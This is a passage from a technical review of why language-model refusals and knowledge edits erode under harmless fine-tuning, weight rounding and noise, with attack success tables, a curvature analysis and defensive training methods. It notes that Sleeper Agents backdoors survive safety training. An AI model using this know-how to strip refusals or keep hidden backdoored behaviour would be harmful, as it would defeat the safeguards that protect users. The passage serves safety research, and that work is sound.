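Later fine-tuning can damage model edits more than compression does. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated commonsense questions. The table shows the share of MEMIT edits that worked before and after fine-tuning.

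| Model | Edits | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 100 | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 10,000 | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 100 | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 10,000 | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 100 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 10,000 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |

Full fine-tuning barely affected 100 edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama-2. The edits were equally narrow in both models, so narrowness alone can't explain the difference. In the two older models, LoRA removed more edits than full fine-tuning did, although it weakened refusal less in the previous section.

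The way an edit avoids side effects may matter more. AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT, restricts each change to directions that leave the model's existing knowledge undisturbed. In GPT2-XL, 97.2% of 100 AlphaEdit edits worked at first, but only 18.0% worked after full fine-tuning, which had not reduced the success of MEMIT's edits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions freely because they don't affect its training loss. This can't be the whole explanation, since a direction that doesn't affect the loss has no gradient to move the weights along it. The loss on the new data must depend on those directions in some way. Still, AlphaEdit and constrained unlearning are both designed to make a change that leaves everything else alone, and the resulting change can be easy to lose.

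An edit can also stop working even if its own weights remain unchanged. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer. Edited layers take inputs from earlier layers and pass their results to later ones, so changes elsewhere can disrupt a precise edit.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) tested whether edits are unusually fragile by comparing them with facts GPT-2 XL had learned in the ordinary way, across four later training tasks. Editing itself reduced the model's retention of its own knowledge from 100% to about 80%, but the later training did not change that figure. The edited facts were less durable, and those added by one method were especially vulnerable when the later training used a different format.

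This is good evidence that recently inserted facts are more fragile than pretrained ones, because it compares facts with facts rather than refusals with exam answers. But a pretrained fact may have appeared thousands of times in different wordings, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of breadth from that of repetition. A fact is also only a rough stand-in for a safety behavior. An edit that makes a model less toxic has to work on many unrelated prompts, and it may be more or less durable than a change to one answer.

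### Compressing only the difference

A company that serves many customized versions of one model can save memory by storing the shared original at full precision and compressing only what fine-tuning changed. The method BitDelta keeps just the sign of each weight's change and one common size for each weight matrix:

W′ = W + γ · sign(ΔW).

Here W is the original matrix, ΔW is the change, and γ starts as the average size of the changes before a short calibration adjusts it.

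*Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests models with safety training that were later fine-tuned on harmful data. For Llama-2-7B-chat, it reports that compressing the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights reduced the loss of safety from that fine-tuning by up to 66%, while usefulness fell by less than 10%. The safety training was in the original weights, which stayed at full precision, and compression weakened the harmful training in the difference. The result therefore does not show that safety training survives compression of the difference, as the title could suggest. If the original were a pretrained model and the difference contained its safety training, the same compression might weaken refusal instead.

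BitDelta also reverses the advantage that concentrated changes have under rounding. Suppose that 10 weights moved by 0.01 and 990 moved by 0.0001. The average movement is about 0.0002, so if calibration leaves the scale γ near that value, the ten large changes shrink fiftyfold and the small ones double. Rounding to a grid would instead preserve the ten large changes and probably lose most of the others.

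A later training stage does not necessarily make a model harder to compress. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, compressed SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, to 3 bits per weight after each stage of its training. The damage to its predictions and to its accuracy on twelve tests rose sharply after reasoning training, then fell over supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The released model, a weighted average of two checkpoints, was damaged less than either of them.

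Those tests didn't measure safety, and they mostly cover abilities that a model acquires in pretraining. Prasad and Pal compressed the same model, SmolLM3-3B, to 4 bits with AWQ, and its ASR nearly doubled. The late stages made the model easier to compress in general but didn't protect its refusals. The two studies used different quantizers and precisions, so the comparison is loose.

### More refusals

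If safety is fragile because its training was brief, more of the same training should help. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the released models on harmless data, along with versions that had first been trained on 256 or about ten thousand extra safety examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after the harmless fine-tuning. Before it, both versions with extra safety training had an ASR of zero.

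| Model and harmless training | Released | 256 extra | 10,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, 100 Dolly examples | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, 100 Alpaca examples | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, 100 Dolly examples | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama, 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 58.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 9.1% | 21.2% | 16.7% |

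The larger set of safety examples gave better protection than the smaller one in every row, by about 5 to 28 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 330 prompts, where a 5-point difference is within about one and a half standard errors. Training on the ten thousand extra examples also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 63.1% before any harmless fine-tuning.

More surprisingly, the versions with 256 extra examples ended up less safe than the released models in all six rows. A perfect refusal score before fine-tuning therefore did not mean that the refusals would last. The extra examples may have replaced a varied habit of refusing with a more uniform one that was easier to remove, or any additional round of training may make a model easier for the next round to alter. Giving a control model 256 harmless examples before the same fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

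None of this isolates the effect of breadth. That would take an experiment that keeps the number of examples fixed and varies the range of topics, formats and ways of refusing. Narrowly trained behaviors can also be durable. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), some survived later safety training.

### Safety from the start

Putting safety material into pretraining makes it broader, earlier and far more plentiful at once. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues pretrained several 1.7-billion-weight models on different mixtures of text. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst pages into conversations with refusals, and adapted those conversations into articles about ethics. The models below all received the same later safety training, which gave them low attack success rates, and were then trained on harmless school mathematics.

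| Pretraining text | ASR after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics articles added | 20.0% |

The full mixture roughly halved the attack success rate. Because the late safety training was the same throughout, this is the clearest evidence that earlier training affects how well a model's refusals last. Removing harmful text by itself does not seem to have helped, possibly because the model was then trained on little of the material it was supposed to refuse. Early and plentiful safety data reduced the fragility but did not eliminate it. Even with the best mixture, the model answered one harmful request in five after a single round of mathematics training.

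Maini and colleagues also report a lower figure, 8.4%, for a model that saw harmful passages marked with a special tag during pretraining. When this model writes an answer, a search procedure discards the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. This filtering accounts for part of the improvement, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model's own tendency to refuse was more durable.

With ordinary text generation, Sam and colleagues found that refusals lasted best through the mathematics training when the safety material began after about 20% of pretraining. Starting at the beginning of pretraining was best only with the tag and the search procedure. The results didn't improve steadily with the amount of safety material, which suggests that timing has its own effect. Sam and colleagues propose that a model may form shallow habits if it is trained on safety material before it has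 learned much about language and the world. The error bars seem to come from generating answers several times with each model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the pretraining were repeated.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds written reflections on safety to pretraining and reports an attack success rate near zero after fine-tuning on harmless data. The researchers also mixed about 30 of each model's earlier training examples into the fine-tuning data and changed the prompt format so that the model began its answer with a reflection, and both measures contributed to the result. Since ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal in Guo and colleagues' models, the 30 examples could account for much of the protection.

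## Explanations of why safety gives way before other abilities

In experiments so far, refusal has sometimes failed before other abilities and sometimes outlasted them. Most of the clear cases where refusal failed first came from fine-tuning on harmless data. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these cases. The most mathematical one concerns curvature, or how fast the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

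### The cost of a small weight change

Let u(θ) be the average log-probability that a model with weights θ gives to good answers to safety prompts, most of which are refusals. If θ* stands for the weights after safety training and Δθ for a later change, the loss of safety is

Δu = u(θ*) − u(θ* + Δθ).

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes that safety training worked perfectly, so the model's probabilities already match the ideal ones. Δu then equals the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the altered model. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

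Since Δu is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, the original weights lie at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. The cost of a small step therefore depends on how sharply the valley curves:

Δu ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ over the safety prompts and the model's own answers to them, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. The formula multiplies the squared distance moved along each direction by the curvature there, adds up the results and halves the total, so doubling a change quadruples the damage.

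If a model has a single weight z and refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9. Half the Fisher information times the square of the change in z approximates the KL divergence from the model's original output distribution to its new one. For a decrease of 0.1 in z, this formula gives ½ × 0.09 × 0.01, or 0.00045, and the exact divergence is 0.00046. The formula is less accurate for larger steps. Lowering z by 2.2 brings p down to 0.5 and produces a divergence of 0.37, but the formula gives 0.22.

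### Random steps and directed ones

A random step in a model with n weights has, on average, 1/n of its squared length in any one direction. If the model has a billion weights and ten equally sharp directions, those ten together contain an average of one part in 100 million of the squared length. If all other directions are flat, a step of the same length along one of the ten does 100 million times as much damage as a random step. A step with only 1% of its squared length in the ten directions does a million times as much damage as a random step.

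Safety that depends on a few directions can therefore withstand noise and still fail under a directed change of the same size. Concentration doesn't reduce the average damage from noise, which, as explained earlier, depends only on the size of the noise and the sum of all the curvatures. That sum is 20 whether ten directions have a curvature of 2 or ten million have a curvature of 0.000002. Concentration only widens the gap between this average and the damage from the worst change of the same size.

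Many directions with slight curvature can together outweigh the sharp ones. If the other billion directions each had a curvature of 0.0000001, their curvatures would sum to 100, five times the total for the sharp directions, and an experiment that adds random noise to the weights would mostly measure the slightly curved directions.

The same formula also applies to arithmetic and grammar. To explain why refusal fails first, researchers would have to show that refusal's directions are sharper than those of other abilities, or that ordinary weight changes move further along refusal's directions.

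### How harmless training could drift into sharp directions

It is not obvious why training on mathematics would move the weights in the few directions that matter for refusal. Springer and colleagues propose that the weight changes start outside those directions and then bend toward them. They call the circumstances in which this happens the Alignment Instability Condition.

The condition has three parts. Low-rank sensitivity means a few directions hold nearly all the curvature of the safety loss. Initial orthogonality means the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in those directions when training starts. Curvature coupling means the gradient turns toward those directions as the weights change.

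If training follows the slope smoothly, the weights after a short time t have moved by

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + smaller terms,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The part −tg hardly touches the sharp directions, but Hg does, so the distance moved along them grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, and so with t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the gradient had pointed partly into the sharp directions from the start, the loss would grow with t², and doubling the time would multiply it by 4.

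The bending can occur with only two weights, a and b. Suppose both start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is −a + ab, and the safety loss is 4b². At first, training raises only a. Once a is positive, lowering b also reduces the fine-tuning loss, so b begins to fall. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about −t²/2, so the safety loss is about t⁴, which is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2.

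### Limits of the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their condition. The result holds only close to the original weights, and only if all three parts of the condition are true. They didn't measure the curvature coupling in a real model because it would take too much computation.

The proof also has a gap, because the quadratic formula leaves out terms that can be as large as the cube of the step length, and the step length grows with t. The predicted loss grows as t⁴, which is smaller than t³ for short times (0.0001 against 0.001 at t = 0.1), so the omitted terms could cancel it. This happens if the safety loss in the example is 4(b + a²/2)² instead of 4b². The curvature at the start is the same and all three parts of the condition still hold, but the safe region is now a curved valley that training happens to follow. At t =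 0.2 the safety loss is 0.00000016 instead of 0.0016. An appendix to the paper allows for sharp directions that turn during training, but the law then holds only if the coupling is stronger than the turning.

Springer and colleagues checked whether the sensitivity is low-rank. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, reduced each module's gradient to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few directions dominated. Some of this concentration was guaranteed, because 100 gradients can't produce more than 100 directions with any curvature. The evidence for low rank is the steep decline in curvature within those 100 directions.

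They also fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and had a language model grade the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average grades for the harmless datasets.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
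| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Two of the Llama runs with LoRA did no measurable harm, so the damage was avoidable. The Qwen runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, twice that of the Llama runs, which may explain part of the difference between the models.

To predict the damage from each run, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score by applying the quadratic formula, without the ½, to the compressed weight change. After full fine-tuning, the datasets that damaged safety most had higher scores than the harmless ones, with one exception. After LoRA, the score didn't predict harm. Springer and colleagues suggest this is because LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix misses. Developers can't calculate the score before training because it depends on the final weight change. The full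 fine-tuning results support the quadratic formula but aren't evidence for the fourth-power law, which concerns how the damage grows over time.

Wang and colleagues have other evidence that training on harmless data moves the weights in a particular direction. During their runs, the weights drifted steadily toward those of a deliberately unsafe model but did not move along the direction of a safer model. That fits a directed change, but the same drift would occur if the gradient had pointed partly toward the unsafe model from the start.

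### Curvature before and after safety training

Guo and colleagues measured the curvature of their Llama models on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and on 100 science questions paired with correct answers. In the released model, the sharpest direction accounted for 49.1% of the curvature in the 64 sharpest directions for refusals, compared with 27.1% for science. The gap was widest in the last layers, where one layer had shares of 71.8% for refusals and 22.3% for science.

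These figures are shares of each behavior's total curvature, so they don't show which behavior has the sharper direction. If the total curvature for science were ten times as large, its sharpest direction would be more than five times as sharp as the one for refusals. Refusals also vary less than science answers. They tend to use the same few phrases, so their gradients are similar, and 100 identical gradients would put all the curvature in one direction whatever the behavior. A stock reply to harmless questions would be a better control than science answers.

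After safety training on about ten thousand refusals, the sharpest curvature for refusals was roughly a hundred times lower in most layers. Under a quadratic approximation, the model should therefore tolerate weight changes ten times as large. But after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it answered 59.6% of harmful requests, not far below the released model's 75.4%.

The low curvature may show only that the model had already fitted the examples. Guo and colleagues took their 100 harmful prompts from the safety training set, which the model had gone through five times. They also computed the gradients for fixed refusals rather than for answers sampled from the model. In the one-weight example, the gradient for a fixed refusal is 1 − p, so the measured curvature is (1 − p)². Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the curvature a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, but only doubles the distance z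 must fall before p reaches 0.5, from 2.2 to 4.6. The curvature at a very confident refusal is therefore a poor measure of how close the model is to failing. Measuring the curvature on new harmful prompts, including ones the model only just refuses, would be more informative.

Training on 100 harmless examples raised the curvature for refusals 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the final layer's feed-forward network. In the comparison with science questions, it rose 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on harmless examples disrupts a late "routing" step that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

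The rise in curvature could also be a result of the failure. A model that has started to comply gives refusals a lower probability, and by the same arithmetic, 1 − p only has to grow from 1% to 3.3% to produce an 11.2-fold increase. But this effect doesn't explain why the curvature kept falling in the middle layers, so the location of the rise is better evidence for the routing account than its size.

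### Copying the final layer's state

Guo and colleagues also decoded the models' state after each layer for a harmful prompt, as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of typical refusal words with those of typical compliance words. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that the fine-tuned model still carries a refusal signal, which would help explain why ten examples were enough to restore refusal.

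They then ran the same prompts through the models from before and after the harmless training. At the position where the answer begins, they copied the final layer's state from the earlier, safer model into the later one. This restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, which is how far the highest-scoring refusal word leads the highest-scoring compliance word.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model calculates its next-word scores from the final state with only a normalization and one matrix multiplication. Copying that state therefore copies nearly the whole decision, wherever in the network the damage occurred, and would probably restore almost any lost ability at that position.

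Copying the state from an earlier layer restored less of the margin, so the later layers of the fine-tuned model must have undone some of the benefit. This points to damage in the late layers, though not in the final layer alone. Copying the final layer's weights instead of its output would test the claim directly.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-chat opened 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, its token probabilities differed most from those of its pretrained version at the first few tokens, and much less after that. If an aligned model doesn't refuse at the start, it is therefore likely to continue much as the pretrained model would.

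A pretrained model can look safe if its answers are made to start like refusals. Pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue.

This also suggests why safety training stays shallow. The training pushes on each token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a pretrained model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 1% and each later token 95%, training pushes about 20 times harder on the first token than on each later one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related theorem in which the gradients at late positions stay small throughout training.

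However, the depth depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference data in stages. Between the 20th and the 100th token, its models suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as models given standard preference training.

Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety by changing how a model begins its answers. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but task data usually starts straight with the answer. The model gives those first tokens low probability, which produces large gradients there. In their account, the resulting weight changes also disturb the openings of refusals. In Llama-2-7B-chat, most of the damage did come early. Training on SAMSum raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 steps, and only to 25.5% by the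 end of a run of more than 600 steps. On a dataset of database queries, the ASR was 13.6% after 10 steps and 14.9% at the end.

That timing is hard to reconcile with a fourth-power law, in which damage starts slowly and accelerates. But the law applies only to short times, and ten steps may already be too long. In Wang and colleagues' LoRA run, safety did fall slowly at first and collapse later, so both patterns occur.

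Qi and colleagues tested their explanation with a training objective that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrains later tokens only loosely. This reduced the ASR after fine-tuning on SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.2%, but constraining every token equally loosely reduced it to 3.9%. On the database-query dataset, the two methods gave 3.2% and 3.3%, respectively. The tighter constraint on the first five tokens helped a great deal when the training data was deliberately harmful, but made hardly any difference on these harmless datasets.

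Shallow refusals are not always fragile. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT opened 96.7% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I am unable". Fine-tuning it on the same two datasets or on school mathematics raised its attack success rate (ASR) only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. However, the learning rate for Gemma was a quarter of Llama's.

### A pull back toward pretraining

According to Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to their pretrained behavior. Their theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset D₁, which stands for pretraining, and a small one D₂, which stands for safety training. Adding a little of a third dataset makes the model worse at predicting both, and the rates are related by

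rate for D₂ ≈ (|D₁|/|D₂|) × rate for D₁,

up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker one stretches further. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model should lose its safety training about 10,000 times as fast.

The theorem treats the model as if it learned from all the data at once, with each dataset counting in proportion to its size. If this were literally true, a model with that ratio would refuse about one harmful request in 10,000, because almost none of its data contains refusals. But real training happens in stages, and the latest stage has far more influence than its size suggests. The theorem also doesn't include the model's weights.

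In experiments, Ji and colleagues saved a model at several points during fine-tuning and found that training a later version on an earlier version's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier versions may simply have written more predictable text.

Another experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost that safety faster. This effect, called rebound, was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the unsafe examples taught the opposite of the safe ones, so the experiment doesn't show that harmless data makes models return to their pretrained behavior.

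*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* applies the idea of a pull back toward pretraining to fine-tuning in general, and suggests that examples with large gradients trigger it. Such examples also cause large weight changes, which could damage refusal without any pull toward pretraining.

The results with harmless data mostly contradict rebound. Guo and colleagues' models with ten thousand extra safety examples ended up safer than those with 256 in most comparisons, and the Llama-2 models that Hsiung and colleagues trained on more refusals also kept more of them. But Guo and colleagues' models with 256 extra examples often ended up less safe than the released models, as rebound would predict. The safety pretraining experiments fit the broader idea that a behavior lasts longer when more data supports it.

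### Whether safety has directions of its own

The curvature explanation requires safety to depend on a few directions, but other abilities can depend on the same ones. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has separate directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version and ranked the directions by how much of the difference lay along them. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the top-ranked directions.

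That part increased both mathematical ability and harmfulness more than an equally large part along random directions did. The top directions therefore seem to be ones in which a model responds strongly to any training. When Ponkshe and colleagues mixed some harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed these directions from the resulting change, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together.

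The same study also compared the main directions of different weight changes, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). If safety had its own directions, alignment training and harmful training should share them, since both affect safety. Instead, the changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from training on mathematics. In models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between safety training and mathematics training.

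This measure ignores whether two changes point the same way, so a change and its exact reversal score 1. The overlap between mathematics and harmful training may also come from their shared format, since both teach the model to answer a question directly. The comparison covers only the directions in which the weights moved furthest, so it could miss a small set of ranks like the one Wei and colleagues had found, whose removal greatly weakened refusal but left accuracy intact.

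The finding raises two problems for Springer and colleagues' explanation. If harmless updates overlap with safety directions from the start, initial orthogonality fails and the loss should grow with t², not t⁴. If every ability depends on the sharp directions, moving along them should damage the other abilities too, which leaves unexplained why refusal is lost early.

### Predictions for noise, rounding and fine-tuning

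The papers behind these explanations mostly discuss fine-tuning. The table's predictions for noise and rounding follow from each explanation, but the papers don't test those predictions.

| Explanation | Random noise | Rounding | Harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few sharp directions | Much less damage than from a directed change of equal size | Little damage unless the errors line up with those directions | Damage starts slowly and accelerates |
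| Late routing | Most damage from noise in the last layers | Most damage from rounding the last layers | Early loss that is easy to repair |
| First few tokens | Borderline refusals change, in either direction | The same | Fast loss if the data changes how answers begin |
| Pull toward pretraining | No prediction | No prediction | Loss with any data, faster after more safety training |
| Shared directions | Safety and other abilities fall together | The same | The same, if training moves the weights along those directions |

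The noise experiments partly support the idea of a few sharp directions. In Liu and colleagues' Llama model, 4-bit rounding hurt refusal more than noise did, for about the same loss of accuracy. But Kim and colleagues found that random noise could remove a model's refusals while its usefulness declined slowly. This fits the quadratic formula if refusal has more total curvature than usefulness, which nobody has shown. Kim and colleagues' finding also counts against shared directions, unless phrase matching exaggerated the loss of refusals.

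GPTQ rounds weights so that the errors cancel on its calibration text, which pushes them into directions that ordinary text hardly uses. If refusal depends on those directions, rounding acts like a targeted change to refusal rather than random noise. This might explain why the choice of quantizer and calibration text matters, but no study has measured how rounding errors line up with the directions in which refusal is most sensitive to weight changes.

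Some models refused more often after rounding. The quadratic formula can't account for this because it assumes perfect safety training, where any change does harm. Real models' safety training is imperfect, so a small change can help or hurt. Rounding would also push borderline decisions in the first few tokens either toward or away from refusal. More safety training should then help by moving refusals away from the borderline. After 100 more steps of safety training, Liu and colleagues' Llama model had an attack success rate of 9.0% with 4-bit weights, instead of 21.0%.

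The damage that harmless fine-tuning does to safety depends strongly on the data, which is a problem for the elasticity explanation. Some harmless datasets, such as ORCA, did almost no damage. The curvature explanation allows for such differences because each dataset moves the weights in its own direction. Springer and colleagues assume that these movements begin perpendicular to the sharp directions, but it is still unknown whether they do. They calculated the overlap with those directions only after training had finished. Repeating the calculation after each of the first few steps would show how the movement began.

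## Training and compressing models so that safety survives

Control engineers protect a controller from errors in its coefficients by accounting for those errors in the design. Machine learning researchers have tried similar methods to protect refusal, applying some during training, some during compression, and some after fine-tuning has damaged it.

### The worst nearby loss and the average one

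Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights whose loss stays low even at the worst point within a small distance ρ:

min over θ of [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f(θ + ε)].

No program can check every nearby point, so each update uses an approximation. The program computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, and computes the gradient again there. It then returns to the starting point and applies the second gradient. An update therefore takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

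Zeroth-order refinement lowers the average loss under random changes instead. The program picks a random direction v, measures the loss at θ + βv and at θ − βv for some small β, and moves the weights in proportion to

−[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)]/(2β) · v.

If the loss is 0.52 on one side of the current weights and 0.50 on the other, the weights move toward the side with the lower loss. Over many random directions, these steps follow the slope of the average loss around the current weights. The method saves memory because it uses only loss values and doesn't compute gradients.

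Limiting the worst-case increase in loss and limiting the average increase can favor different models. Suppose models A and B each have 100 weights. A's loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and zero in the others, while B's has a curvature of 0.2 in all 100 directions. The worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 in A and 0.001 in B. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every weight raises it by an average of 0.05 in A and 0.1 in B. Sharpness-aware training would therefore favor B, and zeroth-order refinement would favor A.

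### More robustness or just more safety training?

Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then 10 steps of zeroth-order refinement. They refined either all the layers or only four. To choose the four, they added noise to one layer at a time, or rounded it, and measured how much the safety loss rose. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) according to the HarmBench classifier.

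| Change | Original | After safety training | Refined, all layers | Refined, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. Part of the improvement is a lower starting point, since the unrounded model's ASR fell by 4 points. But the extra harm from rounding the weights also shrank, from 10.3 points to 2.3, a reduction of about 2.2 standard errors on 300 prompts. Measured by phrase matching, it shrank less, from 9.5 points to 6.3.

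Safety training did much less against noise. It reduced the extra harm from weight noise only from 6.0 points to 5.3, and from activation noise from 15.0 to 14.4. Nearly all the improvement in those rows comes from lower harm before the noise was added.

The refinement added little. With four layers refined, the ASR at 4-bit weights didn't change, and when activations were also 4-bit, it fell by 2.3 points, or seven prompts out of 300. Under weight noise, the ASR from phrase matching rose slightly, from 14.7% to 15.6%. With all layers refined, the results under that noise were the same as before by all three scoring methods. This is surprising, because the refinement is supposed to protect against random weight noise.

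The refinement may have been too brief to matter. It used 8 random directions per step, or 80 in total, in a model with 8 billion weights. Together those directions contain about one part in 100 million of the gradient's squared length. Perplexity before rounding fell from 9.4069 to 9.4067, which suggests the model hardly changed.

Small differences between models could also explain the gains after rounding. Liu and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing the layers to refine. Before rounding, all three refined models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.0% and perplexities between 9.4227 and 9.4229. After rounding to 4-bit weights, their ASRs were 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7%. The choice of layers may explain this spread, or rounding may shift the ASR of nearly identical models by a few points in either direction.

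Liu and colleagues include the right kind of control, a model that had 110 steps of ordinary safety training. The refined model had a lower average attack success rate than this control under every change. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show whether the difference is more than chance.

The refinement took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the safety training, and used a third of the memory. The safety training reduced ability more than the refinement did, raising perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4 and lowering task accuracy from 67.8% to 66.5%. Liu and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so some of the lower ASR could come from general caution.

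### Gentler fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues used an adaptive version of sharpness-aware minimization, which scales the uphill step to the size of each weight. They applied it during fine-tuning on harmless data, so it flattened the loss on everyday instructions rather than the safety loss. The table compares attack success rates after ordinary full fine-tuning, sharpness-aware fine-tuning and LoRA, all on Alpaca.

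| Model | Examples | Ordinary | Sharpness-aware | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | 100 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama, released | 5,000 | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 100 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 5,000 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, released | 100 | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, released | 5,000 | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
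| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 100 | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 5,000 | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |

Both methods usually protected refusal less at 5,000 examples than at 100. In the released Qwen model, sharpness-aware training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 31 points at 100 examples but raised it by 2 at 5,000. It still helped preserve that model's knowledge, with an MMLU score of 61.9% compared with 50.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, however, sharpness-aware training lowered the ASR by about 18 points at both sizes.

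LoRA worked better in every row and uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. A fair comparison would also check how well each model learned the new task, since a method that learns less of it will also disturb the model's existing behavior less. The sharpness-aware runs also used batches of 10 instead of 20, so they made twice as many updates.

Developers can also change the training data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) filters out harmless-looking examples whose gradients resemble those of unsafe answers. It reports that prompts optimized to defeat refusal succeeded up to 22% less often, while general ability stayed largely intact.

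A low learning rate alone does not always preserve safety. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned three models for specific tasks and found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 became substantially less safe even at a rate of 0.00002. That model was already weak before fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 65.5%, compared with 12.8% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5.

### Making other units take over

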